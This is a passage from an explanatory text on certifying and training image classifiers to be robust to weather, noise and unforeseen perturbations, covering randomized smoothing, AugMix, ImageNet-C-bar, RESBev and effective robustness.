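Cohen and colleagues take a different approach that works for a network f of any size and design. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image x, run f on the noisy copy, repeat this many times, and return the most frequent label. Call this procedure g. Suppose f returns "stop" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then g returns "stop" for every image within distance

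R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution below which a share p lies. Distance now means the square root of the sum of squared changes, not the largest change to any pixel. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

The proof finds the least robust f compatible with p. This f has a straight boundary, perpendicular to the direction in which the image moves and 1.16 from x. If the image moves 0.5 towards the boundary, 90.8% of the noisy copies still fall on the "stop" side. At 1.16 only half do, and beyond that the majority changes. Every other f with the same p does at least as well. Since f could have this straight boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

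Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "stop", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get that label, R rises to 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by about half. Because p is estimated, the certificate has a failure probability, here one in 1,000. It applies to g, not to the original network f.

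Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet classifiers this way in 2019, when they knew of no other certified method that worked at that scale. The last column below shows how much each value would change if the radius were spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 pixel colour image.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Change per value, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
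| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 |

Snow lies outside these sets too. A radius of 1.16 allows each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image to change by 1.16/√3,072, or about 0.021, if all of them change equally. The snowflake in the earlier example brightens a dark pixel by 0.75, which moves the image by 0.75 × √3 = 1.30 across the three colour values, so one snowy pixel already exceeds the radius. More noise would enlarge the radius but also hide the sign. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify stretched regions instead of round ones, as well as several negative results about smoothing.

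### Brightness, blur, fog and rotation

Certificates cover much larger changes if a perturbation is described by its own parameters instead of by its effect on each pixel. In the two-pixel example, let both pixels change by the same amount b, between −0.1 and 0.1. Then 2x₁ − x₂ becomes 0.8 + b, with a range of 0.7 to 0.9 instead of 0.5 to 1.1, and x₁ − 2x₂ becomes −0.2 − b, which stays negative. Even with the constant 0.45, the margin is at least 0.25 without case splitting. The certificate does not cover uneven brightness, which caused far more errors in the German traffic-sign tests.

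Smoothing can use the same description, with b drawn from a normal distribution with σ = 0.1 and added to every pixel. The proof needs only one property, that two brightness changes in a row amount to one change of b₁ + b₂. If 99% of the randomly brightened or darkened copies get the label "stop", the certificate covers every uniform brightness change of up to 0.23. With separate noise on each pixel and σ = 0.5, it covered a uniform change of only 0.021. The argument fails if the camera cuts off values at pure black or white, because two changes in a row may then no longer equal one change of b₁ + b₂.

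Successive contrast changes multiply, so their logarithms add. When Gaussian blurs are applied in succession, the squares of their widths add. A width cannot be negative, so the random blur has to come from a one-sided distribution. Li and colleagues use this kind of transformation-specific smoothing in their method TSS.

The simple fog model has the same structure as blur, since the densities of two layers of fog add up. Suppose g adds fog of random density from an exponential distribution with mean μ and takes the majority label. If the image already contains extra fog of density β, each outcome becomes at most e^(β/μ) times as likely as before. Errors that made up a share 1 − p of the copies therefore make up at most e^(β/μ)(1 − p), which stays below one half as long as

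β < μ · ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

With μ = 0.01 per metre and p = 0.99, this certifies up to 0.039 per metre of added fog, enough to remove 86% of a sign's contrast at 50 metres. But p can reach 0.99 only if f already classifies the sign correctly in nearly all of the random fogs, including some thicker than the certified limit. The fog model also assumes that the fog is the same grey everywhere and ignores the rounding of pixel values, which is a serious omission in dense fog.

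Rotation is harder because it requires interpolating between pixels, so two five-degree turns do not produce exactly the same image as one ten-degree turn. A smoothing certificate must also bound the interpolation error. DeepG, a system for geometric changes, instead bounds each pixel's value over a range of angles and passes the bounds to a verifier.

The ranges may have to be very narrow. In one set of 100 VNN-COMP problems, a camera looking at objects indoors moves or turns slightly, for example turning by up to 0.00025 degrees in either direction. The best verifiers proved 93 of these problems and refuted six. Covering turns of up to five degrees either way would take 20,000 certificates of that width for each image.

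### Certificates over a learned perturbation set

Certifying robustness to snow requires a learned variation model G(x, z). Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, define the perturbation set of an image x as all images G(x, z) with z inside a fixed region. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which generates a new image from an image and a list of random numbers. They prove that it meets their criteria for how well a learned set fits perturbed data, and they list image corruptions and lighting changes as uses.

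A verifier can certify a classifier f over such a set by treating G and f as one network whose input is z. VNN-COMP includes a small case of this, in which a generator slants handwritten digits and a classifier classifies them. Six verifiers solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight refutations. The method is the same for snowstorms, though they are much more complex than slanted digits.

Smoothing over z is possible too, and the same radius allows a larger change in each number when there are fewer numbers. Spread evenly over eight numbers, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of 0.41 in each, compared with 0.021 for 3,072 pixel values. But smoothing over z requires generating new weather on the clear image x, and a car in a snowstorm has only the snowy image. This didn't matter for brightness, because adding more brightness to a changed image is equivalent to changing the original by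 a different amount, but a learned snow generator generally lacks this property.

Such a certificate covers real weather only to the extent that the learned set matches it. It proves that f(G(x, z)) = y for every allowed z, so it doesn't apply to a real snowy photograph that differs from all of these generated images. If G could reproduce every real snowy photograph to within 0.05 per pixel, a proof would have to cover every generated image together with all pixel changes of up to 0.05 (about 13/255) around it. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already down to about 35% at 8/255 for pixel changes alone.

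No one can prove that 0.05 is the right figure for all future snowfalls either. It has to come from measurements on real photographs, which support only a statistical claim about similar weather. The traffic-sign experiments suggest that the mismatch can be large, since training with one simulator's snow gave less than half the benefit on another simulator's snow.

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee that works with any simulator. If a sign keeps its correct label in 1,000 independent random snowfalls, its failure rate over the simulator's snowfalls is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Some of those snowfalls could still cause the sign to be mislabeled.

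### No classifier is invariant to everything

If a classifier gives different labels to two images, f(a) ≠ f(b), then the perturbation that turns a into b changes its answer. So whatever its training method, a classifier that is invariant to every possible perturbation must give every image the same label, like a network that always returns "stop".

More data doesn't remove the problem. If an image v is missing from the training set, there can be two possible worlds that agree on all the training images but not on the correct label of v. Training gives the same classifier in both worlds, so its answer for v is wrong in at least one of them. Any guarantee therefore has to assume something about how the new images relate to the old ones. One such assumption is that the perturbation stays within a given radius. A bound by Dai and colleagues instead assumes a link between the unknown perturbations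 and those used in training. Other results let the learning algorithm observe successful attacks or decline to answer.

### Learning from attacks without a description

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies algorithms that have no description of the perturbation set but can interact with an attacker. Its theorems concern binary classification and use two measures of how flexible a family of classifiers is.

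A family of 1,024 classifiers illustrates both the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. Each classifier calls an image readable if its contrast is above a different threshold. The VC dimension is the largest number of images that the family can label in every possible way. Here it is 1, because no threshold can make the lower-contrast of two images readable and the other unreadable. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learning algorithm by choosing images one at a time and revealing each label after the algorithm predicts it. Here it is 10. The algorithm can always predict the label that most of the remaining thresholds give, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them, and 1,024 = 2¹⁰.

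Suppose first that the attacker is perfect. Given any classifier and any labelled image, it either returns a perturbation that causes an error or correctly reports that none exists. The algorithm goes through the training images, learning from each error the attacker finds, and repeats until a full pass produces no errors. In the example, at most ten passes can contain an error, so the algorithm needs at most eleven passes, or 11,000 queries for 1,000 training images. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with enough training images, the resulting classifier is also robust on new images from the same source.

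They also prove that this kind of learning is possible only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. If the threshold can be any real number, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, even though the VC dimension is still 1. In this case, known perturbations are easier to handle than unknown ones. An algorithm with a full description of the perturbation set can learn a robust classifier, according to earlier work that they cite, but one that can only query an attacker cannot, even with unlimited clean images.

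A perfect attacker is generally infeasible to build, and its builder would have to specify the perturbation set. With an imperfect attacker such as PGD, the algorithm can keep each classifier until an attack succeeds, and stop once enough attacks in a row have failed against the same classifier. In the example, 540 consecutive failures show with 95% confidence that the attacker succeeds on fewer than 1% of new images. The algorithm needs fewer than 6,000 attacks in total. But the guarantee applies only to this attacker, and a stronger one may succeed far more often.

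The algorithm can also learn after deployment. If it receives the correct label after every mistake, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever the attacker does. The same bound applies to mistakes caused by natural perturbations such as weather. For a car that reads road signs, however, each mistake is a misread sign on a public road, and the car needs a way to obtain the correct label afterwards.

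The bounds are also far too large to be useful for real networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so the same halving argument allows up to 32 million mistakes. The main versions of these theorems also assume that some classifier in the family is correct on every perturbed image, which can be false when the perturbation is dense fog. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not be easy to implement yet.

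### Declining to answer

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) assumes no perturbation set. The test images may come from anywhere, and an adversary may choose them after seeing the trained classifier. But the algorithm may decline to classify some images, and it receives the whole unlabelled test batch before deciding which.

The guarantee requires both the option to decline and the batch. Without the option to decline, the algorithm would have to guess the labels of images unlike anything in its training data. Without the batch, an adversary could submit a thousand copies of a misclassified image that looks normal, and the algorithm could not detect the suspicious cluster. Practical systems that judge one image at a time therefore cannot have this guarantee.

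The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then searches the same family for another classifier c that agrees with h on the training images but disagrees on many of the test images, and declines to answer wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until no such c remains. The correct labelling belongs to the family by assumption, and it agrees with h on the training images. If h still made many errors on the accepted test images, the correct labelling would be a suitable c, and the search would not have ended.

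Let P be the source of the training images and Q the source of the test images. With high probability,

(share of images from P that it declines) + (share of images from Q that it misclassifies) ≤ ε.

Declining everything would not satisfy the guarantee, because the algorithm must answer on nearly all images of the familiar kind. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is √(d/n), where n is the number of training images and d is the VC dimension. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, ε is 1%, compared with 0.01% when P and Q are the same. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable.

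The inequality does not limit how many images from Q the algorithm declines. The share it declines from Q can exceed the share it declines from P by as much as the statistical distance between the two sources, which is 1 if they have no images in common. A classifier trained only on images taken in sunshine could therefore meet the guarantee on images taken in snow by declining all of them.

In one small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, and in another they repeated misclassified letters many times. A variant of the algorithm that needs no training labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it declined were capitals or the repeated errors. A driving system must respond to a sign before it has a batch of later images to compare, but Goldwasser and colleagues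 point out that the method can also be used afterwards, for example to check a day's images and flag unusual groups for people to inspect.

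## Training for perturbations not known in advance

The theorems about unknown perturbations assume the algorithm can query an attacker or decline to answer. Most researchers look for something simpler, a training method that makes a network robust to perturbations it never trained on. They test such a method by leaving some perturbations out of training and measuring the network's accuracy on them.

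### Noise that does not prepare a network for other noise

The obvious approach is to train on many kinds of perturbation and hope that the network learns to handle perturbations in general. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested this on photographs in 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and clock. They trained 50-layer ResNets from scratch on images with blur, low contrast, rotation and other changes, including two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a separate random amount to every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

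Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on one type of image distortion beat human observers on that type, although the people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. The researchers also trained two networks, each on every image type except one of these two noises. Each network did well on the eight types it had trained on. On the noise left out, accuracy was about 11% to 14%, compared with 6.25% for random guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

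Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise look similar to people, but they leave different information intact. For example, five neighbouring pixels might all have the true value 0.5. Salt-and-pepper noise might turn them into 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and a network can recover the original by ignoring pure black or white pixels. Uniform noise might turn them into 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. That rule does not help here because no pixel is black or white, so the network has to average the neighbours instead. This difference would explain why a network handles eight kinds of damage but fails on the ninth, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

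People do not need practice with each specific perturbation. Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone who has never seen confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival, and they would like a self-driving car to do the same.

### Augmentation helps with corruptions that look similar

Training on one kind of change sometimes helps with another. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied when this happens by training networks on CIFAR-10 images overlaid with edited copies of themselves. Networks trained with shifted or otherwise moved copies did much better under motion blur, although no training image contained motion blur, while those trained with recoloured copies did not improve. Shifted copies probably helped because several of them overlaid look like a blur.

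To measure such resemblance, they used the last internal layer of an ordinary trained network. For a transformation t, they computed how far t moves the features of an image and averaged this over 100 images:

v(t) = average over images x of (features of t(x) − features of x).

The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average v to the *nearest* of 100,000 edits sampled from the scheme.

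Suppose v has only two numbers, motion blur lies at (3, 1), and a scheme produces edits at (0, 0), (2.5, 1) and (−4, 2). The nearest edit is 0.5 away from motion blur. The average of the edits, (−0.5, 1), is 3.5 away, which would wrongly suggest that the scheme produces nothing similar to blur. Using the nearest edit makes sense because a few similar training images are enough to keep the error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

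They calculated this distance for all 512 combinations of nine simple edits and compared it with the networks' errors on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption generally produced networks with fewer errors on it, though brightness was an exception.

This gives developers who don't know which perturbation to expect a reason to make the training images as varied as possible, so that a few of them resemble the perturbed images. It is also a reason to distrust a good score on a fixed list of corruptions.

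### AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds varied images from simple edits. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Draw three short chains of edits at random. The edits rotate, shear or shift the image or alter its colours, for example by inverting its brightest pixels.
2. Apply each chain to a separate copy of the image and average the three results with random weights.
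3. Blend this average with the original image, again in random proportions.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second mixture.
5. Train on the original image with its label, and add a penalty if the network's predictions for the original and the two mixtures disagree.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the predicted probabilities for the three versions, and let M be their average. The penalty is proportional to

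⅓ · Σᵢ Σ_k pᵢ(k) · ln(pᵢ(k) / M(k)),

where k runs over the labels. Suppose there are two labels and "stop" has probability 0.9 on the original and 0.8 and 0.4 on the mixtures. M is then 0.7 for "stop", and the formula gives 0.11. AugMix multiplies this by 12, which makes 1.3, while the cross-entropy loss on the original is only about 0.1. Most of the pressure on the weights therefore comes from the disagreement. The penalty is zero if all three predictions agree on a wrong label, so AugMix also needs the ordinary loss. (AugMix's poor scores on snowy and rainy traffic signs came from a version without this penalty.)

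Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced DeepAugment in 2020. It passes training images through a second network that normally produces similar images, for instance by compressing and rebuilding them, and randomly alters that network's weights and internal values as it processes them. The resulting images usually still show the same objects, but with distortions that nobody wrote a formula for.

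PixMix (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes a training image over a few rounds with either an edited copy of itself or a picture from a separate collection of fractals and abstract patterns. Each round adds or multiplies the pixel values of the two images. The idea is that fractals contain more complicated structure than rotations and colour changes can produce.

All three methods assume that the unknown perturbation resembles something in the random mixture, or that a network whose predictions don't change under the mixture will give stable predictions under the perturbation. They also assume that the label is still correct after mixing, which is doubtful when a fractal is overlaid on an image of a distant speed-limit sign.

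Mintun and colleagues tested AugMix and DeepAugment on corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They made 30 new corruptions, including warps, sparkles and checkerboards, and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by a related feature distance. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this selection method before looking at the results for any augmentation. The table gives plain error rates, not divided by AlexNet's errors.

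| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 and 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix appear equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new set of dissimilar corruptions Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its advantage while AugMix keeps about 60%. The new set isn't simply harder for good networks, because five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, including one pretrained on web images, had errors ranging from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher on it than on ImageNet-C.

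The remaining gains are uneven. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error from 79.0% to 48.0% under single-frequency noise, but only from 76.7% to 74.3% under a corruption called inverse sparkles. A developer who knew only the average improvement could therefore have predicted little about the improvement on a particular new corruption.

### Limiting perceived distance or the movement of features

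The usual pixel limit in adversarial training leaves out not only snow but even a one-pixel shift of the image, which can change many pixel values a great deal. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) replace the pixel limit with a limit on perceived distance, approximated by the internal features of a neural network. If φ(x) is the list of normalised features from several layers, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

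Perceptual adversarial training searches for the image x′ that causes the highest loss while d(x, x′) stays below a limit, then trains the network on x′ with the label of x. The search can change colours, bend outlines and add noise, as long as the features change only a little. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained network against five types of attack not used in training, including small warps and recolouring. They report that its accuracy under the worst of the five was more than double that of the next-best network.

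This approach assumes that the unknown perturbation is hard to see. Snow on a stop sign obviously changes the sign's appearance but not its meaning, so a heavy snowfall may well exceed the limit. Raising the limit to include the snowfall could also let in images with a different meaning, which is the problem Tramèr and colleagues described for pixel distances.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) train on a known perturbation set S and ask how much the loss can increase on an unforeseen set U. They split the network into a part h that computes features and a final part that maps those features to a label. For each image, they take the largest distance between the features of any two versions perturbed within S. The variation V(S) is the average of this distance over images, and V(U) is the same quantity for U.

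Their bound follows in two steps. Suppose the loss changes by at most K when the features move by a distance of 1, and suppose both sets include the unperturbed image. Any image in U then has features within the variation of those of the original, so on average

worst-case loss on U ≤ worst-case loss on S + K · V(U).

Nobody can measure V(U) in advance, so Dai and colleagues assume that it is bounded by a function of the variation on the training set, V(U) ≤ s(V(S)), where s goes to zero as V(S) does. Adding V(S) to the loss as a penalty can then reduce the bound during training.

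With a training loss of 0.5, K = 2, V(S) = 0.1 and s(v) = 3v, the bound is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. If the penalty halves V(S) and the training loss rises to 0.55, the bound falls to 0.85.

The usefulness of the bound depends on the function s. If the features are a linear function of the pixels and snow can change a pixel by 24 times the training limit, as in the earlier snowflake example, then s(v) = 24v and the bound in the example rises from 1.1 to 5.3. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.5% for the correct label, so the guarantee is worthless there. In a deep network, a feature can stay constant under every small pixel change but change sharply under snow, and then no such s exists.

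The penalty can still help when the bound gives little information. Dai and colleagues report that it improved accuracy under attacks left out of training, and that it worked best when combined with perceptual adversarial training.

### Attacks held back from training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA to test such claims. The benchmark has six attacks that developers may not train on, including warping, changes to the compressed form of the image, fog and snow. The fog attack adjusts the fog pattern to maximize the classifier's loss, and the snow attack does the same with the direction and brightness of the flakes. Random versions of the new attacks hardly affected the classifier. In the paper's example, light snow optimized by the attack did more harm than heavy random snow.

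A network's score for an attack is its accuracy summed over six attack strengths, divided by the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack, and multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means that the network is half as accurate as the best result from training against the attack. Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with different limits on the change to each pixel.

| Pixel limit in training (levels out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score on the pixel attack | Average score on the six held-out attacks |
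|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against small pixel changes can also improve robustness to attacks not used in training. Once the limit on the largest change exceeds about 4 to 8, robustness to those attacks declines, even though robustness to the known attack keeps improving for a while. A developer who tested only the pixel attack would have chosen a limit of 16 and lost almost five points on the held-out attacks and nine points of clean accuracy. Limiting the sum of squared changes instead of the largest change worked better, with a best average of 50.7 at 76.8% clean accuracy.

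These averages combine fog and snow with attacks that are more like pixel noise, so they don't imply that pixel training protects against weather. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that pixel training did worse than plain training on rainy traffic signs.

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues added 18 new attacks to ImageNet-UA and again found that the usual robustness measures did not capture robustness to unforeseen attacks. MultiRobustBench, another benchmark from 2023, varies both the type and the strength of attack. Dai and colleagues used it to test 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Average accuracy had improved over the years, but every network did worse than random guessing against the worst of the attacks.

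### A driving model with five seen and five unseen disturbances

In video, the previous frame limits what the current one can look like, which provides another way to prepare for unknown damage. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this for networks that turn images from six car cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings.

RESBev adds two parts to such a network. A predictor takes the features of the previous map and the car's own movement and computes what the current features should be. A reconstructor then searches the features from the current, possibly damaged images for information that fits the prediction:

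final features = prediction + α · (matching information from the current images).

The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input, so the network can rely mostly on the prediction when the images are bad. In training, the current images are always damaged, and the features of the undamaged images serve as the target. The approach assumes that the street changes little between frames and that the recent past contains enough usable information. It assumes less than augmentation does about what the damage looks like.

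Zhuo and colleagues trained with five disturbances: fog, excessive brightness, lost frames and two pixel attacks. They tested on these and on five others: snow, darkness, failed cameras, random noise and a third pixel attack. They simulated all ten at three severities on real driving scenes. The scores give the percentage overlap between the marked vehicles and the true ones, first without RESBev and then with it.

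| Network | No disturbance | Five seen | Five unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 → 33.3 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 9.2 → 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 → 55.9 | 15.5 → 32.8 | 16.0 → 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 → 43.1 | 16.1 → 31.6 | 14.0 → 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 → 47.0 | 23.4 → 38.8 | 24.6 → 39.5 |

The unseen disturbances reduced performance no more than the seen ones, unlike the two noises in the 2018 experiment. This is partly because several of them resemble the seen ones. Darkness and excessive brightness both multiply every pixel by a factor, below 1 for darkness and above 1 for brightness. A failed camera and a lost frame both remove the true picture from one or more cameras. The held-out pixel attack adjusts pixels to mislead the network, as the two training attacks do. By the reasoning of Mintun and colleagues, the network should do well on these. Snow and random noise are better tests,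 though the simulated snow also lowers contrast, as fog does.

A second reason is that the result depends little on the current images. With RESBev, LSS scored 28.39 in fog, 28.35 in snow, 28.34 with failed cameras and 28.36 in darkness. Such different kinds of damage would be unlikely to produce nearly identical scores if the network were getting much information from the damaged images. The predictor alone reached 26.7 on the seen disturbances, compared with 29.0 for the whole system.

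Predictions from earlier frames may be unreliable if those frames are damaged too. Zhuo and colleagues therefore damaged every frame in sequences of 50 and used each reconstructed map to predict the next. For the five disturbances seen in training, scores after 50 steps were at most 2% lower than after one step. The prediction still can't include a car that has just come into view, which only the current images can show.

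The baseline in the table is an unmodified network. The same network trained on the same five disturbances would be a stricter baseline, since it would separate the benefit of using earlier frames from the benefit of training on damaged images. The method would help less with road signs than with vehicles. In fog, a sign has the least contrast when it is far away, so frames from earlier in the approach contain less information about it than the current frame.

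### Whether public corruptions are still unknown

ImageNet-C was meant to represent perturbations not known in advance, and researchers have now used it to compare methods for seven years. Two August 2026 papers from the same group report results on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions are dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that features in a network's early layers change less under corruption than those in deeper layers. Over five epochs early in training, its method compares the output of each filter in the network's first stage on clean images and on degraded copies, and saves the set of filters with the best score. It then keeps the more stable half of this set and replaces the rest with altered copies of the stable filters, such as mirrored or transposed versions. The resulting set stays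 fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that the first layers are most robust early in training and lose robustness as training continues. They propose either freezing these layers at an early epoch, or resetting them to an earlier state partway through training and changing them only slowly from then on. Freezing worked slightly better the earlier it happened, in a range that began at epoch 0, so part of the benefit may come from hardly training these layers on clean images rather than from anything they learn early on.

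The table shows the group's results from adding these methods to AugMix. The figures are mean corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better. The two papers have different AugMix baselines.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, first paper | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| with *Suppress and Diversify* | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| AugMix, second paper | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| with early freezing | 70.8 | 73.6 |
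| with resetting | 68.9 | 75.1 |

The two methods that helped most on the familiar corruptions slightly worsened results on the dissimilar ones. Other methods besides AugMix have also helped less on dissimilar corruptions than on familiar ones. *Suppress and Diversify* gives results for 28 networks and training recipes on the full ImageNet. Its method lowered the ImageNet-C error in all 28, by 3.3 points on average. It lowered the ImageNet-C-bar error in 16, raised it in ten and left it unchanged in two, with an average improvement of 0.7 points. In the second paper, freezing and resetting combined with five existing techniques lowered the ImageNet-C error in all ten cases, by 2.7 points on average, but raised the ImageNet-C-bar error in six. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, freezing and resetting alone improved both scores for all five network designs tested.

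Tuning may explain some of this gap. *Suppress and Diversify* uses degraded images to choose stable filters, and it compares seven ways of making them. It settles on changed contrast combined with added noise, citing theSimplicity of this combination and its accuracy on ImageNet-C and on a second test with the same 15 corruptions. ImageNet-C also contains changed contrast and three kinds of noise. No network was trained on the test corruptions in the usual sense, but the method kept filters that are stable under similar changes.

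This one choice probably made little difference. The seven options scored between 33.2% and 34.9% on ImageNet-C, while eight runs of the method with different random seeds ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. The concern is that researchers have made many such choices since 2019 and kept those that raised the score. Hendrycks, who helped create ImageNet-C, also co-developed AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix. He and his colleagues deliberately left out of AugMix edits that duplicate the test, such as contrast changes. But Mintun and colleagues found that overlaying shifted copies of an image still resembles motion blur, and that inverting bright pixels resembles impulse noise. They also note that the four extra corruptions supplied for tuning resemble the 15 in the test, so tuning on the extra four gives little protection against overfitting to the test.

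Some progress on ImageNet-C does not come from such resemblance. *Suppress and Diversify* reports results for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, which combines several augmentations with much longer training. This recipe reduced error from the standard recipe's 76.7 to 66.5 on ImageNet-C and from 79.4 to 66.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, so the improvement was larger on the dissimilar corruptions. Clean accuracy also rose by five points, so part of the improvement comes from the model being a better classifier overall.

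The same paper tested the method on six networks that segment street scenes, using simulated corruptions and ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The method improved the overlap score by an average of 4.1 points under simulated corruption but by only 0.9 on ACDC, where two of the six networks got slightly worse. Most of the ACDC gain comes from one network, GCNet, which rose from 36.3 to 40.1. In the group's other paper, GCNet scored 38.9 on the same photographs without any special method, and against that baseline its gain would be 1.2 points instead of 3.8.

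The ImageNet-C corruptions are still useful for testing whether a network copes with ordinary blur and noise, but a small gain on them is now weak evidence of robustness to anything else. ImageNet-C-bar has been public since 2021, and gains on it could also become weak evidence of broader robustness. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions the way data is split, using some for tuning and keeping dissimilar ones for a final test. Their procedure can also generate new dissimilar corruptions after a method is finished. They suggest doing this for driving systems, which might pass every common benchmark and still fail in glare.

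## Robustness gained from large and varied training data

Part of the modern recipe's gain on unfamiliar corruptions came from its higher overall accuracy. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of web images also classify unusual pictures far better than older networks do, but this may be because they are more accurate in general or because their training data already contains pictures of the same kind.

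### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) gives the example of two networks. The first network's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a test set from another source, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points, compared with five for the first.

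To separate robustness from general accuracy, they plot many ordinary networks, with standard accuracy on one axis and accuracy on the shifted set on the other, and fit a line. A network's effective robustness is its height above that line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is standard accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set, and β(acc₁) is the value of acc₂ the line predicts. This measure compares a network with a whole population of networks, whereas the relative corruption error described earlier compares it only with AlexNet. Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

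Suppose the fitted line, with invented numbers, is

ln(β/(1 − β)) = 0.9 · ln(acc₁/(1 − acc₁)) − 0.5.

For a network with 75% standard accuracy, whose logit is 1.10, the line gives 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.5 = 0.49, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 62%. Suppose a new training method raises the network's standard accuracy to 80% and its shifted accuracy from 62% to 66%. The line predicts 67.9% shifted accuracy for a network with 80% standard accuracy, so the effective robustness is −1.9 points, even though shifted accuracy rose by four points. Taori and colleagues call this four-point gain relative robustness. They want a method to improve both measures, because a method can also raise a network above the line by lowering its standard accuracy.

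### Natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, covering both natural and synthetic shifts. A natural shift uses unmodified photographs collected differently from the training set, while a synthetic shift uses existing images altered by computer, as in ImageNet-C. One natural test set was ImageNetV2, whose makers repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on the old and new photographs, but every ordinary network did worse on the new ones.

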